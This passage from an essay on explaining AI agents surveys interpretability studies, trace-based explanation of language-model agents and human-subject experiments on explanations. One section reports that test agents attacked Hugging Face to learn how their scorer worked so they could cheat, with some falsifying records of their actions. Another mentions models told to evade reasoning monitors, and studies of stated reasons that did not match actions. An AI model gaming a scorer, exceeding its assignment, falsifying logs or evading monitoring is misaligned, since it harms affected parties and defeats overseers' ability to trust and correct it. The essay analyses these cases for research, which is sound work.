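Taufeeque and colleagues found that the channels don't represent a path's length, which casts doubt on the explanation that the agent took the shorter of two paths to save steps. That explanation also sounds plausible, since the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training. But the agent usually takes the shorter path because it is the first to connect the box to the target, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. One could still say that the agent prefers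 short paths, and that this is how the network implements the preference without a separate entry for it. By Dennett's standard, which is whether treating a system as having a desire predicts what it does, that description works for ordinary levels but fails for the level where the agent took the longer path.

An agent can also have a plan that isn't the reason for its action. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible moves, but its network plays well even without the search. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network both represents later moves and uses them to choose the next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced this as far as seven moves ahead in some positions.

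Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then examined which move each of the network's 15 layers would produce if its output were used to choose the move. In 8,648 chess puzzles, a middle layer had found the winning move, but the network played something else. Of these puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate. The network still represented the winning line, and removing part of it still made the winning move less likely, so the lookahead had not failed. Later layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They do not claim to know exactly how the preference for safe play works inside the network, and they ran this test on only one network.

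If a program had read the middle layers and reported that Leela moved its rook to force checkmate, it would have described a real plan that the network did not follow. To show that a plan explains an action, someone has to change the plan and see whether the action changes too.

Langley ruled out explanations from opaque learned policies. These experiments partly undercut that position because they show that a policy can become less opaque with enough work. But Sokoban is an unusually easy case, because the network's activations line up with the squares of the board and the researchers knew what a plan for pushing boxes would look like. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

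To explain why a learned rescue robot took a detour, an engineer would have to guess that its network represents something like "injured person at square 14", find where that representation is, remove it and check whether the robot then stays on its route. With a BDI robot, the engineer could run the same test by deleting one line from a list of beliefs.

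## What kind of explanation do agents built on language models need?

A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To turn it into an agent, developers give it a goal in words and a set of tools, such as a web search or a booking system. The model generates reasoning and a tool request. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a step limit.

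Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move her flight to Friday, as late in the day as possible, for no more than $50. The agent looks up her booking and searches Friday's flights. The search returns seats at 3 pm for $20, 6 pm for $40 and 9 pm for $80. The agent writes that 6 pm is the latest flight within the limit, books it and tells the customer.

An agent built on a language model resembles the systems studied by both branches of explainable AI. At each step it is a black box, a network with billions of weights that turns text into more text. Across steps it has a stated goal, facts it has collected and often a written plan, much like a BDI agent. But while a BDI agent's stored beliefs determine which plans it can use, a language model reads its earlier notes with the rest of its input, and nothing in the program forces it to act on them.

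If the customer asks "Why 6 pm?", an engineer could score the words the model read, quote the reason the model wrote, or go through the execution trace, the record of the agent's observations, steps, tool calls and actions.

### Scores or traces

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, define the difference between predictors and agents formally. A static predictor computes y = f(x), with one input x and one output y. An agentic system produces a trajectory

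τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is its action and oₜ is what it observes. A prediction is right or wrong by itself, whereas an agent succeeds or fails over the whole trajectory. A network that loops many times internally still counts as static if people judge it only on a single output.

The definition doesn't mention goals or beliefs. It is closer to Langley and colleagues' 2017 distinction between explaining one decision and explaining a long stretch of activity than to the distinction between data-driven and goal-driven explanation.

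Chaduvula and colleagues began with a static task, sorting job adverts into IT and other work. They used SHAP and LIME to find the words behind each prediction, then measured whether those words kept the same order of importance when the input changed slightly. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, explanations of a simple formula that adds up weighted words scored 0.86, and explanations of a small neural network scored 0.61. These scores measure stability rather than faithfulness, since a method that always ranked words alphabetically would be perfectly stable without reflecting how the model made its predictions.

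They then ran agents on two sets of tasks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, such as rebooking or cancelling a flight, and AssistantBench has 33 that involve finding information on websites. Another language model, GPT-5, read each trace without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged violations of six rules:

- the agent's actions fit the user's goal;
- it follows a coherent plan;
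- it calls tools with valid settings;
- it picks the right tool for each job;
- it keeps track of the facts so far;
- it notices errors and recovers from them.

In the airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was an agent losing track of the facts, for example by booking a Friday flight after the customer had switched to Saturday. GPT-5 flagged this problem in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with the flag and 73.5% of those without it. This is a drop of 36 percentage points, or the 49% relative reduction reported in the paper's abstract.

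Invalid tool calls were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor mistakes by agents attempting more complicated things.

The samples are small, and some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper lists 28 successes and 22 failures on the airline tasks, but its percentages fit 31 and 19. If the totals were 31 and 19, only 16 runs had lost track of the facts, and 10 of them failed. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 flagged a wrong choice of tool in 48% of failures and in neither of the two successes. It also flagged both successes for straying from the user's goal, but two runs are too few to conclude that straying helps.

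To compare traces with feature attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each rule. They trained a simple model to predict success from these values and applied SHAP to it. Fitting the user's goal was the most influential (0.47), while keeping track of the facts and making valid tool calls each scored just over 0.4. They conclude that attribution can summarise which mistakes tend to go with failure but can't locate the mistake in a particular run.

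The comparison is uneven because SHAP explained a model that never chose an action or read a trace. Nobody applied an attribution method to the language model's choice at a particular step, so the experiment can't show what such a method would have found. The conclusion is still plausible. Scores for the booking step might show that "$40" and "late" influenced the choice of flight, but they would look just as sensible if the agent had searched the wrong day two steps earlier.

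A flag in a trace doesn't establish what caused a failure either. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their flags are only correlated with failure. To show that a lost fact caused a failure, someone would have to correct the fact, rerun the agent from that point and see whether it succeeds.

They propose packaging an explanation with the evidence for it and the results of any checks. For the airline agent, the package would contain the steps that led to the booking, the customer's request, the search results, and a note of whether the agent made the same choice when someone replayed the task.

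### From a trace to a story

A customer won't read a trace, and some are too long even for a language model. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn the trace into a structured report and then into a short narrative for ordinary users:

1. A program converts the log into a standard list of steps, separating what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
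2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one by one, such as "on Friday" and "no more than $50".
3. For each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled, judging by its next action. It also proposes what evidence there is for each, and points to the place in the trace.
4. Ordinary code throws out any proposal that points to something missing or of the wrong type. It then compares what the agent treated as settled with the evidence and gives each requirement a label.
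5. A language model puts the report into words, with instructions to add nothing that the report doesn't contain.

The evidence is internal if the agent wrote it and external if a tool or the agent's environment supplied it. This gives eight possible labels for each requirement.

| Does the agent act as if the requirement is settled? | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
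| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |

The $50 limit is fully grounded if the search returns a price of $40 and the airline agent notes it before booking the 6 pm flight, and ungrounded if the agent books a flight without ever seeing or noting a price.

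Vineis and colleagues count "ungrounded" and the three "missed" labels as mismatches between behaviour and evidence, but not "self-grounded". An agent that writes "this flight costs $40" without checking, and then books it, could therefore pass as consistent, although readers can see from the label that the only support was the agent's own word. The report also doesn't assess whether the agent's final answer is correct.

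The third step makes this quite different from looking up a BDI agent's beliefs in its log. The language model infers what the agent assumed from what the agent did next. People interpret one another in the same way, and the model's inferences are just as open to error.

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from three agents answering questions that required several steps of research. For comparison, they gave each trace to a language model and asked it to explain what the agent had done. Both methods used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Asking directly produced no explanation for 99 of the traces (18%), even after 20 attempts, while the step-by-step method always produced one.

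People then rated explanations of 32 of the traces in four respects:

- faithfulness, or whether the narrative matches what the agent did, with no unsupported claims, omissions or distortions;
- exhaustiveness, or whether it includes everything essential;
- linguistic quality, or whether it is clear, organised and concise;
- overall quality as an explanation.

They judged 12 of the 26 direct explanations unfaithful to the trace, and none of the 32 from the step-by-step method. Overall quality was good for 31% of the direct explanations and 97% of the step-by-step ones. Across all four ratings, the step-by-step method won 80 of 104 comparisons, tied 23 and lost one.

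A further comparison suggests that the improvement comes from how the full method builds the structured report. The researchers asked the language model to fill in the whole report in one step, then used the same narrator as before. Compared with reports that a person had written from the traces, these one-step reports scored 0.06 out of 1, while those from the full method scored 0.82. The scoring was strict, since any error in an entry made the whole entry wrong. Raters found 90% of the narratives based on one-step reports at least partly faithful to those reports but only 55% good overall, because a narrator that follows a report closely also repeats its mistakes.

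These results are good evidence against asking a small model to explain a long trace unaided. But a larger model might do much better. The human-written reports also used the researchers' own format, which favours a method built to fill it in, and the raters looked at only 12 different questions.

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted a faithful explanation to reflect the process behind an output. Vineis and colleagues use "faithful" more narrowly, checking whether a narrative matches the trace. If the airline agent wrote a false reason for booking the 6 pm flight, a narrative that reported that reason would pass this check.

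They also had another language model, Muse Spark, rate the narratives. It rated 83% of the direct explanations as good overall, while people rated only 22% of the same set as good. It identified 11 of the 33 narratives that people had rated as poor overall. This is a reason for caution about the flags in Chaduvula and colleagues' experiments, which all came from a language model, though a different one with a different task.

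### What agents say, believe and do

Poker is useful for comparing an agent's words with its actions because players have to act on guesses about cards they can't see and opponents they don't know. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play Texas Hold'em against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles, such as cautious or reckless.

Before each action, the agent wrote a short explanation and committed to a move. After each hand, it also updated a profile of every opponent, which scored five traits, such as aggressiveness, from 0 to 1. A language model auditor then compared the explanation with the move, the opponents' profiles and figures from the game, including the agent's chance of winning. A second check used fixed rules.

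The auditor classed 43% of the explanations as "rationalised", meaning that they contradicted the facts, gave an implausible justification or left out a belief that mattered. The rate was 31% before any shared cards were dealt and 61% to 65% afterwards, when there was more to take into account. It was also higher for risky moves (77%) than for safer ones (38%), and ranged from 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55% for GPT-4.1-mini.

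These figures probably measure the quality of the explanations more than their faithfulness. A poor player can honestly explain a bad bet, but the explanation would score lower in the audit because it doesn't fit the odds. A model that bet for some other reason but described the odds correctly would pass. The fixed rules flagged every risky move, so they may have treated risk itself as a sign of rationalisation.

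The opponent profiles allowed a better test, in which Wang and colleagues changed one trait, kept the rest of the situation the same and asked the agent to decide again. Each change multiplied or divided the odds of the score by about 12, so an aggressiveness of 0.5 became 0.92 or 0.08. They repeated this 50 times for each model and direction.

Changing an opponent's aggressiveness altered the move in 26% of cases, and the effect was in the expected direction 89% of the time. The figures for risk tolerance were almost the same. Random variation between runs could not explain the pattern, so the agents were using their profiles to some extent. Yet in about three-quarters of cases, even a drastic change did not alter the move. If an agent writes that it folded because its opponent was aggressive, the profile alone can't confirm that reason.

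Models can also use similar names for different beliefs. Aggressiveness is easy to judge from how often a player raises, and the models soon ranked the fixed-style players on it in much the same order. They disagreed about risk tolerance, although they were watching the same behaviour. An explanation such as "I thought he was a risk-taker" may therefore mean different things from different models.

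The auditors also had trouble judging degree. They were right at least 95% of the time about whether an agent had overestimated or underestimated an opponent's trait. But their scores for how well a profile matched the opponent's behaviour had a correlation with the real match of between 0.12 and 0.72, depending on the auditor.

### Does written reasoning count as a cognitive explanation?

The airline agent's note about the latest flight within the limit has the form of a cognitive explanation. It contains a goal, a belief about prices and a preference for a later flight. It is a true explanation only if that goal, belief and preference led to the booking.

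We have more reason to believe a language model agent's written reasoning than the rationales for the Frogger agent, which a separate network produced by imitating human players. The language model writes its reasoning before it acts and reads it again when choosing the action, so the reasoning can influence the choice. For difficult problems, the model may need this reasoning to reach the right answer.

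But the model also reads the customer's request, the search results and its instructions, and any of these could determine the action even when the reasoning is consistent with it. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave plausible reasoning that had little to do with what produced their answers. They also cite Alpha Arena, a 2025 project in which language models traded shares and cryptocurrency and often explained their trades in ways that didn't match what they had done.

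Companies still rely on written reasoning because it is the easiest way to see what an agent may be about to do. Gizmodo reports that a mid-2025 paper, whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. That finding is based largely on tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts worry more about the precedent, since other companies may go further and build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

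Written reasoning seems acceptable as an explanation if it can be tested, though Langley would probably reject it because the policy behind it is opaque. An engineer could lower the price of the 9 pm flight to $45 and rerun the airline agent. If the agent was following its stated reason, it should now book the 9 pm flight. If it keeps choosing 6 pm, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The engineer would need to repeat the test, since a language model can make different choices in identical situations.

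A second test is to edit the reasoning, for example by replacing "$50" with "$100" in the agent's notes, and see whether the booking changes. A third test needs no rerun. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend matching each stated intention with the tool call that follows and its result, to show where the agent's actions differ from what it wrote.

Until someone has run such tests, an agent's written reasoning is best treated as testimony. It can be evidence of why the agent acted, sometimes very good evidence, but there are weaker grounds for calling it the reason than for a condition that a BDI agent's software checked.

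### "Why did they do it?"

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to find out why for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

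An unintended flaw in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. According to the investigators, these agents still wanted to make the automatic scorer pass them, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked. Learning about the scorer seems to have mattered more to them than stealing the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help one another.

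This is a cognitive explanation, with a goal, some beliefs and a preference for helping other agents. The agents falsely believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, so having the right answer was not enough for them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. As with the rescue robot and the heap of clothes, someone who knew the facts but not this belief would have found the behaviour baffling.

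The evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. With both, the investigators could trace a message back to the agent that wrote it and compare it with that agent's reasoning at the time.

Many agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning and wrote openly about fooling the scorer. An admission like this is easier to believe than a reason that makes the agent look good. The investigators aren't sure why these agents acted as though the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, so other agents may not be as candid.

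Wijk and colleagues are careful about how much they claim. They call their answers preliminary and write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" the wish to understand the scorer. They had several reasons for caution:

- Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made its motives look better than they were.
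- Most transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained some falsified records. Those that the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- They had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

Because the investigators had no access to the model, they could not test whether changing the agents' supposed motive would have changed their behaviour. With access, they could have told new agents that the scorer checked only the answer, and seen whether they still looked for clues. They could compare what hundreds of agents wrote with what they did, so their description of the agents' words and actions is well supported, but their account of what caused the behaviour is somewhat less firm.

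Another question is where the motives came from. One researcher at OpenAI told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they took requests from strangers so readily. Checking this was outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

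That resembles Malle's distinction between a person's reasons and the history behind those reasons. A trace can record that an agent had the goal of helping its peers. To find out how the agent acquired that goal, investigators would need the training records and probably several versions of the model to compare.

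## Do explanations of either kind help the people who receive them?

Erasure tests, probes and reruns can show whether an explanation is true of a system. Finding out whether it helps anyone takes experiments with people. These usually measure one or more of five things:

- satisfaction, from a questionnaire about whether the explanation was complete, detailed enough and so on;
- trust, from a questionnaire about whether the system seems reliable, predictable or safe;
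- understanding, from people's own descriptions of how the system works, a quiz, or a rating of how well they think they understand it;
- prediction, from people's guesses about what the system will do next;
- team performance, from how quickly or how well a person and the system finish a task together.

The measures can disagree. A rescuer may like a short, confident explanation that is wrong, or trust a robot less because a good explanation revealed its weaknesses. People can feel they understand a robot and still guess wrong about its next move. A rescuer who stops to study an explanation may understand the robot better but finish the search later.

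### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to comparing the two branches directly. Its experiment compared saliency maps, which come from data-driven research, with reward bars, which display reward decomposition. Each bar shows the future score that an agent expects from one source.

The researchers trained an agent to play a simple strategy game they had written. At each turn the agent had to attack one quarter of the map, which might hold an enemy fort or a friendly town. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies were harmed. Each possible attack had six bars, including one for damage to enemy forts. To make the saliency maps, a program changed one property of an object at a time, such as its health or which side it was on. The more this changed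 the agent's expected score, the brighter the object appeared.

The 124 participants, from Oregon State University, had never taken an AI course, though 78% had played at least ten hours of similar games. Four groups followed the same 14 decisions, seeing the maps, the bars, both or neither. Before each decision, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. Then they saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end they wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions, giving a quarter of the marks for each of four basic ideas, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

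People who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). "Significantly" means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. People who had seen only one kind did not do significantly better than people who had seen neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing the bars, with or without the maps, made a significant difference (p = 0.012), but the difference for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

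The groups also noticed different things:

| What people wrote about the agent | How many wrote it | How many of those had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It tries to maximise its score | 46 | 36 had seen the bars |
| It considers its future score | 13 | 9 had seen the bars |
| It fears penalties that it has no reason to expect | 8 | 8 had seen the bars |
| It behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen the maps |

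About half the participants saw the bars and about half saw the maps, so splits of 9 out of 13 and 10 out of 15 could easily be luck. The researchers also chose these four ideas from a list of 18 because they differed between groups. The difference over maximising the score is clearer but not very impressive, because the researchers had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Participants who then wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score were partly repeating the instructions.

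The result about penalties is better evidence. During training, the agent made some random moves that hit its own side, and it learned to expect the resulting penalties. It still expected them after training, when it no longer moved at random. Eight people spotted this fault in the agent's values, all of them among the roughly 60 who had the bars.

Good descriptions did not lead to good predictions. No group predicted best throughout, and none improved over the session. At three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, which is a natural guess for someone who has seen no explanation. People with both explanations were also slower, by more than the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars added together. They ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three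 groups combined.

Each kind of explanation did help with particular decisions. In one, the agent ignored a tank that threatened an ally and attacked another enemy. Most people (77%) predicted this wrongly, and most of those who got it right had seen the bars. In another, the agent's own health mattered most, and everyone who had only the bars predicted wrongly. The few people who had both kinds of explanation and got it right seem to have combined them. For four decisions, at least three-quarters of the people with no explanation predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so that people who don't need one can ignore it.

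Two other studies fit the idea that saliency maps help people see what an agent responds to, but not necessarily what it will do. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents that seemed to play almost identically. One had learned to rely on "hint pixels", which the researchers had added to the screen to give away a good move. After watching the plain videos, 68% of the students thought this agent was responding to the ball. After seeing the saliency maps, 68% said it was responding to the hint pixels. The hint pixels were a planted fault in a fixed place, like the snow behind the wolves in the LIME experiment, and few real faults are so easy to see. In a Pac-Man experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), maps of the important objects were no better than plain screenshots for predicting the agent's behaviour.

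### Better predictions without more trust

Causal explanations, which link an action to its later effects in StarCraft II, did improve people's predictions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested them on 120 people recruited online, most of whom had little experience of the game.

Each person watched five short clips of an agent playing. One group could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action, and received causal explanations with a diagram. A second group received a more detailed version. A third received simpler statements that an action was likely to increase some quantity, and a fourth received no explanation. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. On average, people with the causal explanations got about 5.5 of the 8 right, compared with 5.1 for the detailed version, 4.5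 for the simple statements and 4.2 for no explanation. The causal explanations were significantly better than the simple statements and no explanation. Here too, more information did not help more, as the detailed version was not significantly better than the simple statements or no explanation.

In the questionnaires, people rated the causal explanations higher than the simple statements for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. They did not feel that they understood the agent significantly better, although they predicted its behavior better. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although the paper's abstract lists it among the measures that improved. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

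The causal diagram describes the game and not the agent's choices, so these people may have predicted better because they understood StarCraft better, rather than the agent. Jacovi and Goldberg refused to treat better performance as proof of faithfulness for this kind of reason. Someone who only needs to anticipate the agent benefits either way. An engineer looking for a fault in its policy would benefit less, because the diagram would look the same with or without the fault.

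### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff tested the explanations that his algorithm draws from a BDI agent's goal-plan tree. He kept 104 of 161 online participants after excluding those who failed an attention check or gave contradictory answers about trust. The participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations and a third received none.

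Trust ratings were significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. With contrastive explanations, the median rating out of 5 was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With no explanation it was 3.33 and 3.5, and with full explanations it was between 3 and 3.2 for both.

Winikoff also asked participants whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, people with full explanations were significantly less likely to think so than people with none. He suspects that overly long or complex explanations can lower trust and confidence. He also reports in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference was not significant.

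The length theory also doesn't easily explain which versions people preferred. At the end of the survey, everyone saw both versions of each explanation and chose between them. People preferred the full version in the same two situations where it had lowered belief that the system was right, and the contrastive version in two others.

Winikoff has a plausible account of one of these preferences. The robot had turned a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it in the air. Because of that comparison, the explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Someone who had never thought of tossing it would find the answer irrelevant. He recommends letting people name the foil themselves.

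The study's limits are fairly severe. Participants read descriptions and never used either system. Contrastive explanations improved people's rating of their own understanding in only one of six situations, and did not improve the perceived quality of the explanation in any. With so many tests, one or two borderline results could be due to chance. Trust in each system also correlated with trust in technology generally (0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone), so people's answers partly reflected attitudes they already held.

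Listeners may also need different reasons for the same action. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, compared the role of goals and beliefs in a robot's explanations for children and for adults. They started from the premise that a good explanation takes account of who receives it.

Winikoff reports that in a later study by the same group, explanations in a health application for children with type 1 diabetes made participants less likely to follow its recommendations. Kaptein's team speculated that the explanations repeated things people already knew. For example, a child who has often been told why vegetables are healthy may not want to hear it again from a robot.

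### Working with an agent

People who work alongside an agent have to read its explanations while doing their own work. Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, had 16 people each work with a BDI agent to deliver six coloured blocks in a fixed order. The partners could not see each other and coordinated by message. In one session the agent announced what it saw and did, such as going to a particular room. In the other it also gave its goal, such as finding an orange block there. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* calls the first style transparent and the second explainable, and warns that explaining can overload people.

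Teams took about as long with the explanations (596 seconds on average) as without them (593). But people felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing (6.1 out of 7, against 5.1). Of the 16 people, 15 thought the agent gave the right amount of information when it included the goals, while 10 thought it gave too little when it left them out.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that reading the explanations may have taken as much time as better coordination saved, or that the agent's goals were obvious anyway. Several participants had assumed that the agent would cooperate, and it did. Times varied by a standard deviation of nearly two minutes in the sessions with explanations, so 16 people were too few to reveal a modest benefit.

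*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) measured understanding and performance in separate experiments. In both, people played Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building, with a simulated robot teammate. The robot chose its actions with a small decision tree. It displayed either nothing about its choices, a short phrase about the current one, or the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

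In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play that paused every two minutes for a quiz. Both the phrase and the tree helped them answer questions about how the robot was deciding, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do.

In the second, 30 people built a house with the robot against the clock, and the tree gave nobody an advantage. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the phrase than with the tree or with nothing. The 17 faster players took longer with explanations than without, and longer still when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing. Paleja and colleagues think these players already understood the robot's behaviour well enough that the display only distracted them. Yet players overall rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it displayed the tree than when it displayed nothing. The tree was also a completely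 faithful explanation, because the robot used it to choose its actions.

Paleja and colleagues sorted players into "experts" and "novices" by clustering their solo building times, but all the players had at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft. The result is a good reason to test for expertise in future studies, but weaker evidence about how real beginners would do.

One experiment was too small to settle the matter. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play Overcooked, a cooking game, with a learned agent that picks readable subtasks such as putting an onion in a pot. The agent announced each subtask in text, in speech or not at all. Players averaged 114 points with explanations and 125 without, not a significant difference (p = 0.14). The researchers had planned for a large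 effect and acknowledge that they had too few people to detect a medium one. Nearly all the players (92%) rated their familiarity with games at 6 out of 10 or higher, so there were hardly any inexperienced players to compare them with.

Players who heard the explanations improved by 11.2 points a session, compared with 8 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who had none. This difference was not significant either, but Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may speed up learning. The groups finished at about the same level, so the players who improved fastest must have started lower, perhaps by chance or because the voice distracted them at first.

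If the right amount of explanation depends on the person, an agent could try to adjust it. *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 60 people in a simulated search-and-rescue task. An agent called RescueBot made suggestions and supported them with confidence levels, feature attributions and counterfactuals. One version varied the amount of explanation at random, while the others adapted it to the person's trust, performance or workload.

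The version that adapted to performance gave people more information when the team seemed to be falling behind. Its users scored 19.2 points on average, against 25 for users of the random version, but they were more satisfied with the explanations (4.23 out of 5, against 3.74). Verhagen and colleagues think the extra reading further slowed the people who were already struggling most. Adapting to trust or workload raised trust without significantly changing the score. Since everyone received explanations of some kind, the experiment can't show whether any version was better than no explanation.

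### Is lower trust a failure?

The MYCIN team hoped that explanations would make doctors more willing to accept the program's advice. By that standard, an explanation that lowers trust has failed. The usual reply is that explanations should produce warranted trust, which matches how well the system performs. Kaptein takes this view in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (2020), writing that a robot's explanations help users judge how far to trust a decision. This matters in health care, where patients can be harmed by rejecting good advice as well as by following bad advice.

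Suppose the rescue robot proposes 100 detours, 80 to real casualties and 20 to heaps of clothes. Without explanations, rescuers approve 72 of the good detours and 16 of the bad ones. With explanations, they approve 68 and 6. Total approvals fall from 88 to 74, so a trust questionnaire would probably show a drop, but correct decisions rise from 76 to 82. However, the rescuers also turn the robot away from 12 casualties instead of 8. If missing a casualty is far worse than wasting a trip, the explanations have done harm even though they led to more correct decisions.

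The reply is therefore right about the aim, but it doesn't justify every drop in trust. It does justify the drop among Greydanus and colleagues' students, who learned that an agent was relying on hints, and among those who stopped trusting the wolf classifier once they saw that it relied on snow. It doesn't justify the drop caused by Winikoff's full explanations. He describes his systems as trustworthy, so the people who came to doubt that the systems had acted correctly were wrong.

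The same fact limits what he can claim for contrastive explanations. They raised trust in two trustworthy systems, but empty reassurance might have raised it too. To show that the explanations lead to warranted trust, an experiment would also need a system that makes mistakes, and people would have to trust it less when it made them.

### Comparisons still to run

None of these experiments compared a perceptual explanation of an action with an explanation of the same action in terms of beliefs and goals. Winikoff and Harbers compared cognitive explanations with each other or with none. Verhagen and colleagues varied how much information people received from methods designed to explain predictions. Anderson and colleagues came closest, but both their displays concerned the agent's expected score. The maps showed what affected the score, and the bars showed where it came from. Their agent also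 received an accurate picture of the game, so people never had to work out whether it had misperceived something or chosen badly.

A fairer test would use a system that can go wrong in either way, such as the rescue robot. In one trial it would mistake a heap of clothes for a person, and in another it would correctly recognise a resting rescuer as a person but drive to them unnecessarily. Participants would receive an explanation based on pixels, one based on goals, both or neither. They would then try to find the fault and predict what the robot would do next time. The pixel explanation should help them find the first fault, and the goal explanation should help with the second. Judging by Anderson and colleagues' results, participants given both might be the best at describing what went wrong but the worst at predicting the robot's next move under time pressure.
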